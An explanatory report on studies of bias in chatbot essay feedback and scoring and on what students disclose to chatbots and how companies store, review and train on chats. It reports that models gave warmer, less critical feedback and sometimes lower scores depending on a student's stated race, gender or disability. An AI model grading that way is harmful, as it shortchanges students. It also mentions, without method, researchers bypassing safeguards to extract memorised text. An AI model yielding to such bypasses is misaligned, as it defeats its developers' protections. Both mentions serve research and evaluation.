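Names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels, and these effects were often hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, names associated with Black people raised the share of words in the feedback that came from the list for Black students. Names that were not male or not white also slightly raised the shares for the disability and unmotivated lists.

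The exact words also depended on the essay topic. For race and gender labels, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for the community service and Mars essays, compared with 63% to 72% for labels about learning needs and motivation. Tan and colleagues found that many of the differing words were near-synonyms, but the lists are still a poor guide to feedback on essays about other subjects, such as history. The lists are also specific to American stereotypes, and the study tested one label at a time.

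All four models are old as of December 2026. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that biased associations have persisted across generations of models, and argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons in which LLMs selected students, and the size and even the direction of the bias differed between versions of the same model. Newer chatbots may therefore favour different groups or show smaller gaps, but new tests are needed to find out.

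No student read the comments, so the study can't show whether anyone learned less. The researchers inferred from word counts and from reading examples that criticism was missing, but they didn't count how many useful criticisms each student received. Teachers who didn't know the labels could check that inference by counting the substantive suggestions in each set of comments.

A student who wants to mention dyslexia can also say what feedback would help, for example by asking about problems with argument and evidence before spelling. Sparks describes a similar approach by Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who uses her own AI writing coach. Sacurom leaves students' backgrounds out of her prompts and gives a specific goal, such as writing four or five sentences per answer instead of one to three. Sparks reports no test of whether this removes the bias.

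### The parallel with teachers

Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Research on teachers has found a similar pattern. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes an experiment in which 113 white teachers commented on a poorly written essay, believing that a Black, Latino or white student had written it. They gave more positive feedback to minority students than to white students for work of equal merit.

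According to the abstract of *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (2012), teachers favoured the Black student in this way only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators. Tan and colleagues also cite research by Croft and Schmader in which people who were worried about appearing racist held back criticism of minority students.

The same pattern must have a different immediate cause in a chatbot, because a chatbot has no colleagues to support it and no reputation to worry about. The pattern may come from teachers' comments in the training text or from raters' preferences, or the words in the label may make related words more probable. The effect of the "White" label suggests this last explanation accounts for some of the identity words, but the experiment can't separate the three.

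Teachers' bias can take forms other than extra praise. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes an experiment by Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian in which 963 American teachers commented on the same mathematics work, paired with different student photographs. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the teachers to emphasise their high standards and the student's potential to meet them.

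This instruction made the feedback more balanced, with 38.6% mentioning both strengths and weaknesses, compared with 26.4% from the other teachers. But negative comments about the student's ability were also more common (2.7% compared with 0.5%), and they increased for both Black and white girls. Negative comments about effort increased significantly for every group except white boys. As with the groups in the trial by Steinbach and colleagues, that alone is weak evidence of a difference between white boys and the others.

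A short instruction can therefore change feedback in ways its author didn't intend, even when experienced people follow it. Asking a chatbot to be encouraging or to meet a student's needs could have similar side effects.

Students do not need protection from criticism. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager et al., 2014), seventh-graders received critical comments from their teacher, and some also received a message that the teacher had high standards and believed they could meet them. The message made students more likely to revise an essay in one experiment and improved their final drafts in another. The effects were generally stronger for African American students than for white students.

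All of these students received criticism, so the experiments don't directly compare criticism with praise. They do suggest that replacing criticism with praise is the wrong way to encourage a student. A teacher's expression of confidence in a student may mean more than the same words from a chatbot, which has no history with the student.

### Gender in the essay and gender in the prompt

The warmer tone towards girls also appeared in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026; first released in November 2025). The study used another 600 student essays and somewhat newer models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model based on Qwen, and Llama 3 8B.

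In the first experiment, the researchers swapped gendered words in 600 essays, changing male words to female ones in 300 and female words to male ones in the other 300. For example, "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys" became a sentence about a girl and cowgirls. They told the model nothing about who wrote the essays. In the second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and described the student as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

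To compare the feedback, they used embeddings, which convert a text into a long list of numbers (3,072 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of their measures of difference is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists. A distance of zero means the lists point in the same direction.

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback significantly in all six models, with small effects (d = 0.26 to 0.29). The reverse change made no significant difference on this measure. For GPT-5 mini, the shift was 0.0094, compared with an average distance of 0.161 between two rounds of feedback on unchanged essays.

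Stating the student's gender had a significant effect in only three models: GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference between John, Emily and Alex.

#### Does a different embedding mean biased feedback?

Some of these differences may be harmless. Feedback on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls, which changes its embedding even if the advice is identical. The lack of an effect in the other direction suggests that repeated words don't fully explain the differences, though the two sets of essays were different. Replies that address the student by name will also differ between John, Emily and Alex. Consistent with this explanation, feedback for Alex differed significantly from feedback for both John and Emily in all three affected models.

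Du and colleagues found that girls got more personal and enthusiastic comments, as in the Stanford study, but also more direct orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". Boys got more suggestions beginning with phrases such as "You could". The researchers worry that this encourages boys to make their own choices and girls to follow instructions.

The researchers' counts only weakly support this second finding. GPT-4o mini's replies scored 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex on a measure of language that supports a student's independence. The gap between John and Emily is small, and Alex, whose gender was not stated, scored lowest. The researchers also drew their samples of 50 replies from groups where the embeddings differed clearly, which probably makes the contrast look larger than it would in ordinary feedback.

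The result for tone is more convincing because two teams found it with different essays and methods. It is encouraging that tests found no effect of stated gender on feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek, but both models' feedback still changed when female words replaced male ones in the essay.

### One word and a different score

Unlike feedback, which is usually private, a score can affect a student's grade or placement. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) is mostly a meta-analysis of how well LLMs score short answers, but it also includes a demonstration of racial bias. On 1 May 2024, Hardy gave the default version of ChatGPT a third-grader's story about astronauts and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and other writing conventions. He ran the prompt twice, changing only whether the writer was described as a "White" or a "Black" student.

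ChatGPT gave identical stories a score of 1 for the white student and 0 for the Black student. It described "several" spelling and grammar errors in the first case and "numerous" ones in the second. Both replies also listed spelling mistakes as capitalisation errors, so neither was a reliable assessment.

This single example can't show how often race affects a score. If ChatGPT gave this story a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, regardless of race, one run of each prompt would favour the white student 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Hardy says the example is meant only to show how easy it is to elicit bias, and points out that a teacher may generate just one response.

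The result is also the opposite of the extra praise reported in *Marked Pedagogies*. A model could praise a student in its comments and still give a low mark, since scoring and commenting are different tasks, but one pair of scores is far too little evidence that this happens.

In a second experiment in Hardy's paper, an AI assistant drafted 69 individualised education plans, the documents that set out support for disabled students in American schools, for a hypothetical child whose stated race varied. Small-group or one-to-one teaching appeared in 81% of the plans for white students, 43% of those for Hispanic students and 28% of those for Black students. Timers to keep the child on task appeared in 10% of the plans for white students, 4% of those for Hispanic students and 48% of those for Black students.

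Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Hardy deliberately used poor prompts, so the percentages don't estimate what a careful teacher would get. A teacher who generated only one plan couldn't see the pattern, because each of these measures could be reasonable for an individual child.

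## What people reveal to chatbots: 100,000 shared conversations

A student who tells a chatbot about a disability or a first language may get different feedback, and also discloses personal data, which normally only the company receives. But hundreds of thousands of conversations have appeared in public search results, mostly because users pressed a share button. These leaks exposed those users and let researchers measure what people type into chatbots.

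### How shared chats reached search engines

The share button copies a conversation to a web page with its own address, which the user can send to a classmate or to a teacher who wants to see how they used AI. The page doesn't give access to the rest of the account, but anyone with the address can read it. Search engines find pages by following links and list them unless the site's owner adds a "noindex" tag.

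ChatGPT conversations could appear in search results only if users chose a chat and ticked a box to make it indexable, according to Search Engine Land. Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that Fast Company found thousands of these chats on Google in the summer of 2025. Some users may have ticked the box only to send the link to a friend. OpenAI first defended the box's label as "sufficiently clear", then removed the option because it made accidental sharing too easy.

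The known number of exposed chats rose as people searched more thoroughly. Fortune (2025) reported over 4,500, while 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a much larger collection that one researcher had copied. It included confidential contracts and questions about relationships.

OpenAI added noindex tags and asked Google to drop the pages, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But the Internet Archive, which saves copies of public web pages, already had many of them. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone* (2025) counted 110,000 archived ChatGPT conversations, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* later reported a larger total across several chatbots.

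Pressing the share button in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, appears to have been enough to make a chat searchable, and users seem to have had no warning. In August 2025, the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported that Google had indexed nearly 300,000 Grok conversations, and that Forbes had counted more than 370,000.

Shared chats appeared in search engines again in July 2026, this time from Claude. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports 200 or more such chats. Claude's share button came with a warning that anyone with the link could view the chat, but the warning didn't mention search engines, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting.

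In *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that users control what they share and that the company doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats. That may well be true, but search engines can still find a chat if someone posts its link on a public page. The chats soon disappeared from Google, though many still opened for anyone with the link. Aaj News' *Hundreds of Anthropic Claude chats exposed in search engine results* notes that similar links had also appeared on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo.

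A student who regrets sharing a chat should delete the shared link itself, because a page that no longer appears in Google search results may still be online. Deleting the link won't remove copies that other people have saved.

### How *Chatbot Confessions* searched for personal data

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, used these public pages to study what people disclose. In August 2025 they gathered shared conversations from search engines and web archives, and analysed 100,342 of them: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft Copilot. They kept only what the users had typed.

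The first detection stage used fixed patterns to find data with a predictable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The software replaced each match with a coded placeholder and gave repeated addresses the same placeholder. This hid the real value but still allowed the next stage to detect when two messages mentioned the same address.

Pattern matching can't flag a sentence such as "I'm the only physiotherapist in my village", so in the second stage GPT-OSS 20B, an open LLM running on the researchers' own machine, read the text for details that depend on context. It sorted these details using 44 codes and checked whether several harmless-looking ones could together identify someone. The researchers told it to ignore public information, and in a trial it correctly found nothing private in a request for help with a politics essay on Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's campaigns.

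The LLM then gave each disclosure three scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | Sensitivity | Identifiability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public or harmless | Identifies someone only in combination with other details | A hypothetical mention |
| 2 | Semi-private | A trait many people share, such as a job title | A reference to something specific, without the actual value |
| 3 | Confidential | Identifies someone within an organisation, such as a staff number | The actual value, seen by a limited audience |
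| 4 | Highly sensitive, such as health records, passwords or anything about a child | Identifies someone anywhere, such as an email address | The actual value, in a public chat |

The overall risk is low if no score exceeds 2, medium if the highest is 3, and high if any score is 4. It becomes critical if someone reveals an actual, highly sensitive value, or any actual detail about health or a child. A work email address scores 2 for sensitivity, 4 for identifiability and 4 for exposure, so it is high risk. A question about the format of American social security numbers is also high risk (4, 4 and 1), which seems too strict because it reveals nothing. The risk would be critical if someone typed a real number.

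### What the conversations contained

The detector found 9,623 privacy problems in 8,131 conversations (8.1% of the total). It assigned 8,846 of the problems to one category each, and the table shows the seven largest categories.

| Kind of data | Problems | Share of the 8,846 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | 39% |
| Personal profile, such as name, age, family or job | 2,217 | 25% |
| Identification, such as account numbers | 1,030 | 12% |
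| Contact details | 829 | 9% |
| Financial | 447 | 5% |
| Health | 327 | 4% |
| Passwords and other access data | 250 | 3% |

The detector rated 7,327 of the problems (76%) as low risk, 1,984 as high and 247 as critical. Under the scoring rules, the risk is at least high whenever a public chat contains an actual private value. If the LLM followed the rules, the low-risk cases mentioned private information without revealing it. The 2,231 high and critical problems are a better guide to serious exposure, and they occurred in at most 2.2% of the conversations.

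The detector flagged a much larger share of Copilot conversations (37%) than of Gemini (10%) or ChatGPT (7%) conversations. People may use Copilot more for letters and work documents, or the Copilot chats that reached search engines may have been unusual. The sample included only 2,571 Copilot conversations, all of them shared, so it is poor evidence that Copilot users in general disclose more.

#### How far to trust the 8%

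Three privacy experts checked the detector's work on 200 conversations. By majority vote, 100 contained a privacy problem and 100 did not. The detector caught 69 of the 100 risky conversations and correctly cleared 86 of the others:

(69 + 86) / 200 = 77.5%

It therefore missed 31 risky conversations and raised 14 false alarms. These rates can't simply be applied to the full collection. If the detector had wrongly flagged 14% of all harmless conversations, it would have flagged 14% of the collection even if nobody had disclosed anything, but it flagged only 8%. The 200 conversations were probably harder to judge than most.

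Mollaeefar and colleagues call the 8% a lower bound because they left out uploaded files and the chatbots' replies, and because chats that people never share may be more revealing. The 31 missed conversations also suggest that the true share is higher, but harmless conversations are so common that even a low rate of false alarms could inflate the figure. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of some 92,000 harmless conversations, about 2,800 of the 8,131 flagged conversations would be mistakes.

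The detector probably overcounted location data, often because it flagged the name of a city. It found location data 24 times in the 200 checked conversations, compared with an average of 12 for the three experts. But one expert also marked 24 cases, while the other two marked seven and four.

The detector's misses matter more for students. It found profile data in 40 conversations, while the experts found it in 68 on average, mainly because the detector missed job titles and employers. These are typical quasi-identifiers, details that help single someone out when combined. The researchers also left out religion, race, political opinions and sexual orientation, which they considered too hard to judge reliably, so a personal essay about faith or coming out could pass as harmless.

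### Do people reveal more as a conversation goes on?

The detector flagged a privacy problem in 407 (20%) of the 2,036 longest conversations, about 2.5 times the rate for shorter ones. These conversations made up the longest 2%, and each contained more than roughly 20,000 characters of the user's own text. Among conversations of more than about 180,000 characters, the rate often approached or exceeded 50%.

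Longer conversations give people more chances to mention something private, so the higher disclosure rate doesn't mean people become careless. The typical conversation had only 335 characters. The long ones contained at least 60 times as much text but were only 2.5 times as likely to include a disclosure.

Longer conversations also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. The software split long conversations into pieces and flagged the whole conversation if it flagged any piece. If the detector raised a false alarm on 2% of pieces, it would wrongly flag about 22% of conversations with twelve pieces (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22).

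The timing of disclosures is harder to explain by length alone. Of the 1,182 problems in the long conversations, 709 (60%) were in the last quarter of the user's messages, compared with 149 (13%) in the first. An even spread would put about 295 in each quarter.

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less aware of privacy as they grow comfortable with the chatbot. They also accept a simpler explanation, that a task may call for general background first and specific details later. A student might begin by asking how deadline extensions work and finish by asking the chatbot to write an email to a named lecturer about a particular illness. The email needs details that the first question didn't, so the student has not necessarily come to trust the chatbot more.

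Some of the pattern may come from counting messages instead of words. In a conversation of two very long messages, everything in the second counts as part of the last quarter, even though it is half the conversation. The 60% figure still matters to anyone about to share a long chat, because rereading only the opening would miss most of the risk.

### Why shared chats differ from students' chats

The collection includes only conversations whose users pressed a share button. Someone who asks for help with a panic attack is less likely to share the chat than someone who gets a good recipe, which would make shared chats less revealing than private ones. But people also share chats because they are long or contain finished work, such as a contract, and these may include more names and contact details than a quick question. It is uncertain which effect is larger.

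The researchers also didn't know who the users were. Some were surely students, but the 8% figure covers everyone whose links had reached a search engine or archive by August 2025, including workers and hobbyists. Students' chats could be less revealing, because a question about photosynthesis needs no personal details, or more revealing, because students also use chatbots for job applications and personal decisions.

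Complete chat histories avoid the bias that arises when users choose which conversations to share. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), an LLM judged that 428,865 messages (34.5%) in participants' full ChatGPT histories contained personal information. Much of it came up in ordinary requests for help with education, money, relationships and health. Some participants disclosed personal information in their first messages, and disclosures continued throughout their histories.

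The 34.5% and 8% figures suggest that personal information is a routine part of using a chatbot, and that a history covering several years holds far more of it than any single chat. The gap between them doesn't show how much people hold back when they share conversations, because one is a percentage of messages and the other a percentage of conversations, and the two teams used different lists of what counts as personal. People who give researchers their histories are also volunteers, and may be less private than average.

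### What coursework gives away

Neither study measured coursework separately, but many common requests involve personal data. Ammari and colleagues found that writing job applications was one of the strongest predictors that an undergraduate would keep using ChatGPT. Students can often get the same help while sharing less personal data.

| Text | What it may reveal | What to send instead |
|---|---|---|
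| CV | Name, address, phone number, employers and dates | The entries that need rewording, without the contact details |
| Reflective essay | Health, family, beliefs or a traumatic event | One paragraph, with the identifying events described in general terms |
| Extension request | A diagnosis, the course and the lecturer's name | A request for a template, to complete outside the chat |
| Placement notes | A patient's condition or a pupil's behaviour | An invented case that raises the same question |
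| A classmate's draft | The classmate's name, experiences and ideas | The student's own comments on the draft |
| Unpublished research | Interview transcripts, early results or a partner's data | A question about the method, with made-up data |

*Chatbot Confessions* probably undercounts these risks, because the researchers didn't analyse uploaded files. While checking the 200 conversations by hand, they found users who had uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions. Uploading a file is easier than copying out the relevant paragraph, but it also sends everything else in the file.

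Placement notes need the most care because the people in them never chose to use the chatbot. Student nurses, teachers and social workers write about patients, pupils and clients, sometimes in enough detail for a colleague to recognise them. Futurism, cited by Tech2, reported that the Claude leak included what looked like a real patient's medical report and lists of young children's names and phone numbers. There is no sign that students uploaded these, but students on placement could have access to similar documents.

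Pasting a classmate's draft into a chatbot raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The classmate may be happy for a friend to read an essay about their parents' divorce but not to share it with a chatbot. The obvious solution is to ask first.

Research can be confidential even when it contains no personal data. A table of unpublished measurements may not identify anyone, but a supervisor or company partner may have good reason to keep it private until publication. Privacy tools that look for names and phone numbers would miss it.

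#### How three details identify one student

Removing a name is often not enough to make a message anonymous. Suppose a student removes her name from an extension request before asking a chatbot to improve it. The text still shows that she takes marine ecology, receives disability support and was visiting her parents in Whitby when she fell ill. Those details could identify her among the 120 students in her year in the department.

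| What a reader knows | Students who match |
|---|---|
| Studies in this department and year | 120 |
| Takes marine ecology | 24 |
| Also receives disability support | 3 |
| Also comes from Whitby | 1 |

None of the three details identifies her alone. In the whole year, 24 students take the course, 15 receive support and six come from Whitby. If the three were unrelated, the chance that any other given student matched all of them would be

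24/120 × 15/120 × 6/120 = 0.00125

The chance that at least one of the other 119 students also matches is about 14% (1 − 0.99875¹¹⁹), so a reader who found one match could be fairly confident of having the right person.

To identify her, a reader would need to know the department and have some idea who receives support. A stranger who found the chat on Google probably couldn't do this, but a classmate might, and would then also learn whatever else she had written, such as her diagnosis. The company has less need to combine clues, because she is probably logged in to an account with her email address.

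If she left out Whitby, three students would fit the description, and if she also left out the disability support, 24 would. Neither detail is needed to improve the tone of an email. Changing "marine ecology" to "one of my courses" would help too, and she could put the real name back before sending the email.

### What ten students did with and without a warning

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes how ten computer science students at an American university decided what to disclose. Between March and June 2025, the students used an imitation of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o for tasks such as searching a housing contract, summarising emails and drafting a message. The researchers had planted names, addresses, social security numbers and other private details in the documents. They asked the students to think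 aloud but didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. One left out some email headers at first but later stopped bothering. The tenth barely used the chatbot.

In a second session a few days later, the interface included a privacy notice, a panel that opened beside the chat when a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive data. It listed the sensitive items before anything left the computer. The student could replace an item with a label such as "[Phone number]", swap it for a fake one, or in some cases make it less specific, for example by keeping only the year of a date of birth. They could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

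Three students disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and two disguised nothing. After seeing the panel at least once, four also began to remove some private details themselves before sending their messages.

The panel worked less well for details it didn't flag. The researchers had deliberately made it ignore health and financial details, and students were told in a note that the list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for more. Four others noticed unflagged items, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. A partial warning can lead students to assume that someone else has done the checking. This would be a serious weakness for extension requests and reflective essays, where the most sensitive part is often a sentence about health.

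#### Why they disclosed what they did

Most students shared a detail if they thought the chatbot needed it. One kept the names in a set of emails because a summary without them would be useless, while another removed birth dates from a car lease because they had nothing to do with the question. This rule is sensible but hard to apply because students can't easily tell in advance which details will improve the answer. Several kept information in because they feared that removing it would make the answer less accurate.

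Effort also affected whether students disguised information. One student said he wouldn't normally disguise anything but did so here because it took a single click. Another avoided fake names because he would have had to change them back in the reply.

The students disagreed about other people's data. One was more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's, which she admitted was "not good". Another felt free to share his own details because they were his. The second attitude is better suited to placement notes and classmates' drafts, because the people put at risk have no say in whether the material is shared.

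Some of the students' reasoning would fail in the Whitby example. One student thought an insurance document was safe to share as long as he left out the name at the top. Another understood that combinations of details are riskier than single ones, but concluded that sharing one kind of information at a time was safe. That may not be true if the other details appear elsewhere in the same chat or account.

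#### Did the notice cause the change?

The notice probably caused much of the change, because students reacted to it on screen and explained their choices aloud. But every student had the session without the panel first, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose could also have contributed. Giving half of them the panel first would have helped to separate these effects. The private details were invented, so students may have been more careless with them in both sessions than they would be with their own.

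The test also gave the panel an unfair advantage, because the researchers had written the documents and could ensure that the panel recognised every name and address in them. A real tool would have to handle text it had never seen, and the detector in *Chatbot Confessions* missed 31 of 100 risky conversations.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), a second paper on the same ten students, reports that they answered a survey about protecting sensitive information in chatbots at least a week before the first session. All ten wrote that they could leave such information out, yet almost none did so in the session, when they had a task to finish, so lack of knowledge was evidently not the main problem.

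The students retook the survey at least a week after the second session. All ten mentioned disguising individual details, up from three. But only three described sensitive information as something that can reveal a person's identity, down from five. With so few students, that drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the panel taught them how details combine. Several said they had become more careful, though nobody checked their later chats.

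Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend warning users during a conversation and scanning the conversation before they share it. The scan could stop a private chat from becoming public, and it could check the whole conversation at once, including details that identify someone only in combination. But the company would already have the information by then, which a warning before the user sends each message can prevent.

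## What happens to a student's conversation after it is sent

If an undergraduate pastes a draft essay about her brother's depression into the free version of ChatGPT and asks for comments, OpenAI still has the draft after the chatbot replies. What happens to it next depends on her settings, OpenAI's policies and occasionally a court.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares what the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek may do with users' conversations. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, read their policies, help pages and settings screens between 1 and 23 February 2026. He did not inspect their systems, so his study shows what the companies allow themselves to do, not how often they do it. It covers adults with consumer accounts, and younger students may have different settings. The defaults and retention periods below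 are from February 2026 unless another date is given. Companies change them often, so a student should check her own settings.

### Storage and memory

Besides the draft and the reply, companies may record the time, the device and the IP address, which gives a rough location. Other businesses, such as cloud hosts, analytics services and customer-support contractors, also handle some of this data. All five companies promise in some form not to sell personal data, meaning that these businesses can't use it for their own purposes. But the policies often list types of contractor without identifying which can read the text of a chat.

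Some chatbots also pass data to other products. Gemini can exchange information with Gmail, Google Docs, Drive and other connected apps, and some of these connections work automatically. X may share Grok conversations with xAI, which bought X in March 2025.

A chatbot with a memory feature might store that the student's brother has depression and use it months later, when she asks for help with a psychology assignment. That could make the reply more relevant, or it could change the tone and difficulty of an explanation for no good reason, as the audits with student descriptions found. Christakis warns that users may not be able to see everything stored about them or know how to delete it. A student who deletes the essay chat should therefore also check the memory settings.

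Four of the five services offer a temporary mode: Temporary Chat in ChatGPT, temporary chats in Gemini, Incognito in Claude and Private Chat in Grok. These modes keep a conversation out of the normal history and out of model training. OpenAI and xAI still keep such chats for about 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons. A temporary chat suits a single round of comments on a personal essay, but the student can't reopen it the next day to keep revising.

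### When people at the company can read it

All five companies reserve the right to let people read some conversations, for example to investigate misuse, respond to a support request or improve the product. Google gives the plainest warning, telling Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The other companies mostly explain human review in policies and help pages, which few students will read before pasting in an essay.

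Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before reviewers see it and keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's identity before review. If its safety software flags a chat, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. An ordinary class essay about suicide or extremism could plausibly trigger such software.

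OpenAI's employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, but OpenAI doesn't clearly state how long it keeps reviewed chats. xAI and DeepSeek limit access to authorised staff, but they don't give a separate retention period for these chats either.

Removing the account name does little to hide a student's identity if the draft mentions their brother, his school and their town. Automated filters remove some identifying details like these but can't be relied on to catch them all.

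The companies rarely explain when they select a chat for review, and users usually don't find out whether theirs was selected. Hundreds of millions of people use these services, so the chance that someone reads any one draft is probably small, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it.

### Training defaults and opt-outs

Companies can use consumer chats to train later models. The table shows the settings in February 2026.

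| Service | Training on by default? | How to opt out | Main catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, including on paid consumer plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Google stops saving new chats to the history, though it still stores them for up to 72 hours |
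| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" under Privacy | With training on, Anthropic can keep data for up to five years instead of 30 days |
| Grok | Yes | On X, change the setting under "Grok & Third-party Collaborators"; grok.com has its own setting | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the conversation for training |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, but the policy permits training | The policy mentions an opt-out without clearly describing where it is | Users can't tell what the opt-out covers |

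Christakis concludes that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, although his table is less certain about DeepSeek. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an analysis of 28 documents, King and colleagues (2025) similarly found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all used chats for training. Only Microsoft's policy described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, before training, though other companies may also do so without mentioning it in their policies.

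OpenAI makes it easiest for a student to opt out of training without losing anything, because her chats stay in her history. Google makes her choose between keeping her drafts in Gemini and keeping them out of training. Anthropic's training setting also affects how long it keeps her data, but the five-year retention period doesn't apply to conversations she deletes.

A student who has turned training off in ChatGPT or Grok can still make her essay draft available for training by clicking the thumbs-up on helpful comments. Google's promise not to train on chats with "Keep Activity" off also applies only if the user sends no feedback. The simplest precaution is never to rate a reply in a chat that contains something private.

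Opting out also has limits. It applies only to future training, so it can't remove a draft from a model already trained on it. Companies can still use some chats to detect abuse, and Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its safety software. If a student reopens a conversation about last year's essay in Claude, the current training setting applies to it. X's terms of service, revised on 15 January 2026, give X a broad licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this licence may weaken the opt-out for people who use Grok through X.

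### Can the essay reappear in someone else's answer?

Training on an essay makes the model slightly more likely to produce each next token in it, but doesn't put a copy in a database that the chatbot searches. If the same passage occurs many times in the training text, or is very distinctive, the model may learn to continue it almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

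P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If another user types the essay's first sentence and the model gives each of the next 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.5, the chance of reproducing all 50 is about one in a quadrillion (0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵). If each has a probability of 0.99, the chance is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). At that probability, an exact copy of a 1,200-token essay would still appear only about six times in a million attempts (0.99¹²⁰⁰). A chatbot is therefore more likely to reproduce a memorised sentence or paragraph than a whole essay.

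Leading models have memorised far longer texts. Christakis describes work by Cooper and colleagues (2026), who gave models a short opening from a well-known book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers also extracted nearly all of one novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

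These results show that safeguards in commercial chatbots don't reliably prevent memorisation, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens to a student's essay. Passages from a bestselling novel probably appear in many places in the training text, while a student's draft may appear only once. The researchers also knew how each book began, whereas a stranger wouldn't know the first sentence of an unpublished essay. Even then, some of the extractions took many attempts.

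Christakis cites published tests in which Google tried to make its Gemini 2 models abandon their normal behaviour and output training text. When the models did abandon their normal behaviour, about 0.2% of their output was memorised text, much of it standard code or web content. Google found no personal information in the memorised text, although its detection tools could have missed some.

On this evidence, a single pasted essay is very unlikely to reappear word for word in another student's answer. The essay would have to enter the training data, survive filtering and be memorized by the model, and another user would have to write a prompt that made the model reproduce it. There also seem to be few publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots reproducing identifiable private chats. But nobody has measured the rate for student essays, so we can't say it is zero.

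Repetition could raise the risk that a model memorises a student's writing. A student who pastes in 30 slightly different versions of the same draft gives the company 30 near-copies of many sentences. Developers remove duplicates before training, which greatly reduces memorisation, but near-copies are harder to detect than exact copies.

An idea could also influence a model without any sentence reappearing. Christakis asked all five chatbots about this risk for unpublished academic work. Each called it very low or similar, then recommended precautions such as replacing the name of a new concept with a placeholder. Chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable, as Christakis acknowledges, so these answers are weak evidence of the actual risk. The precaution still makes sense for a thesis with an original theory or for a research partner's results. If a later answer resembled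 a student's standard essay on the causes of the First World War, the similar wording would more likely come from the thousands of other texts on the subject.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Labelled ads appeared below the answers. No ads appeared in Temporary Chats or on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans.

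Ad personalisation was on by default, which let OpenAI choose ads using the current conversation, past chats, stored memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. If a user turned it off, OpenAI used only the current conversation. A student who asked for comments on an essay about marathon training might see an ad for running shoes in either case, but the essay could influence an ad during a later chat about chemistry only if personalisation was on.

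OpenAI promised that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would receive only overall performance figures, not conversations. It also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, so the essay about depression should not have had an ad beneath it. But Christakis found no explicit promise that OpenAI would never use sensitive information to build a profile of the user.

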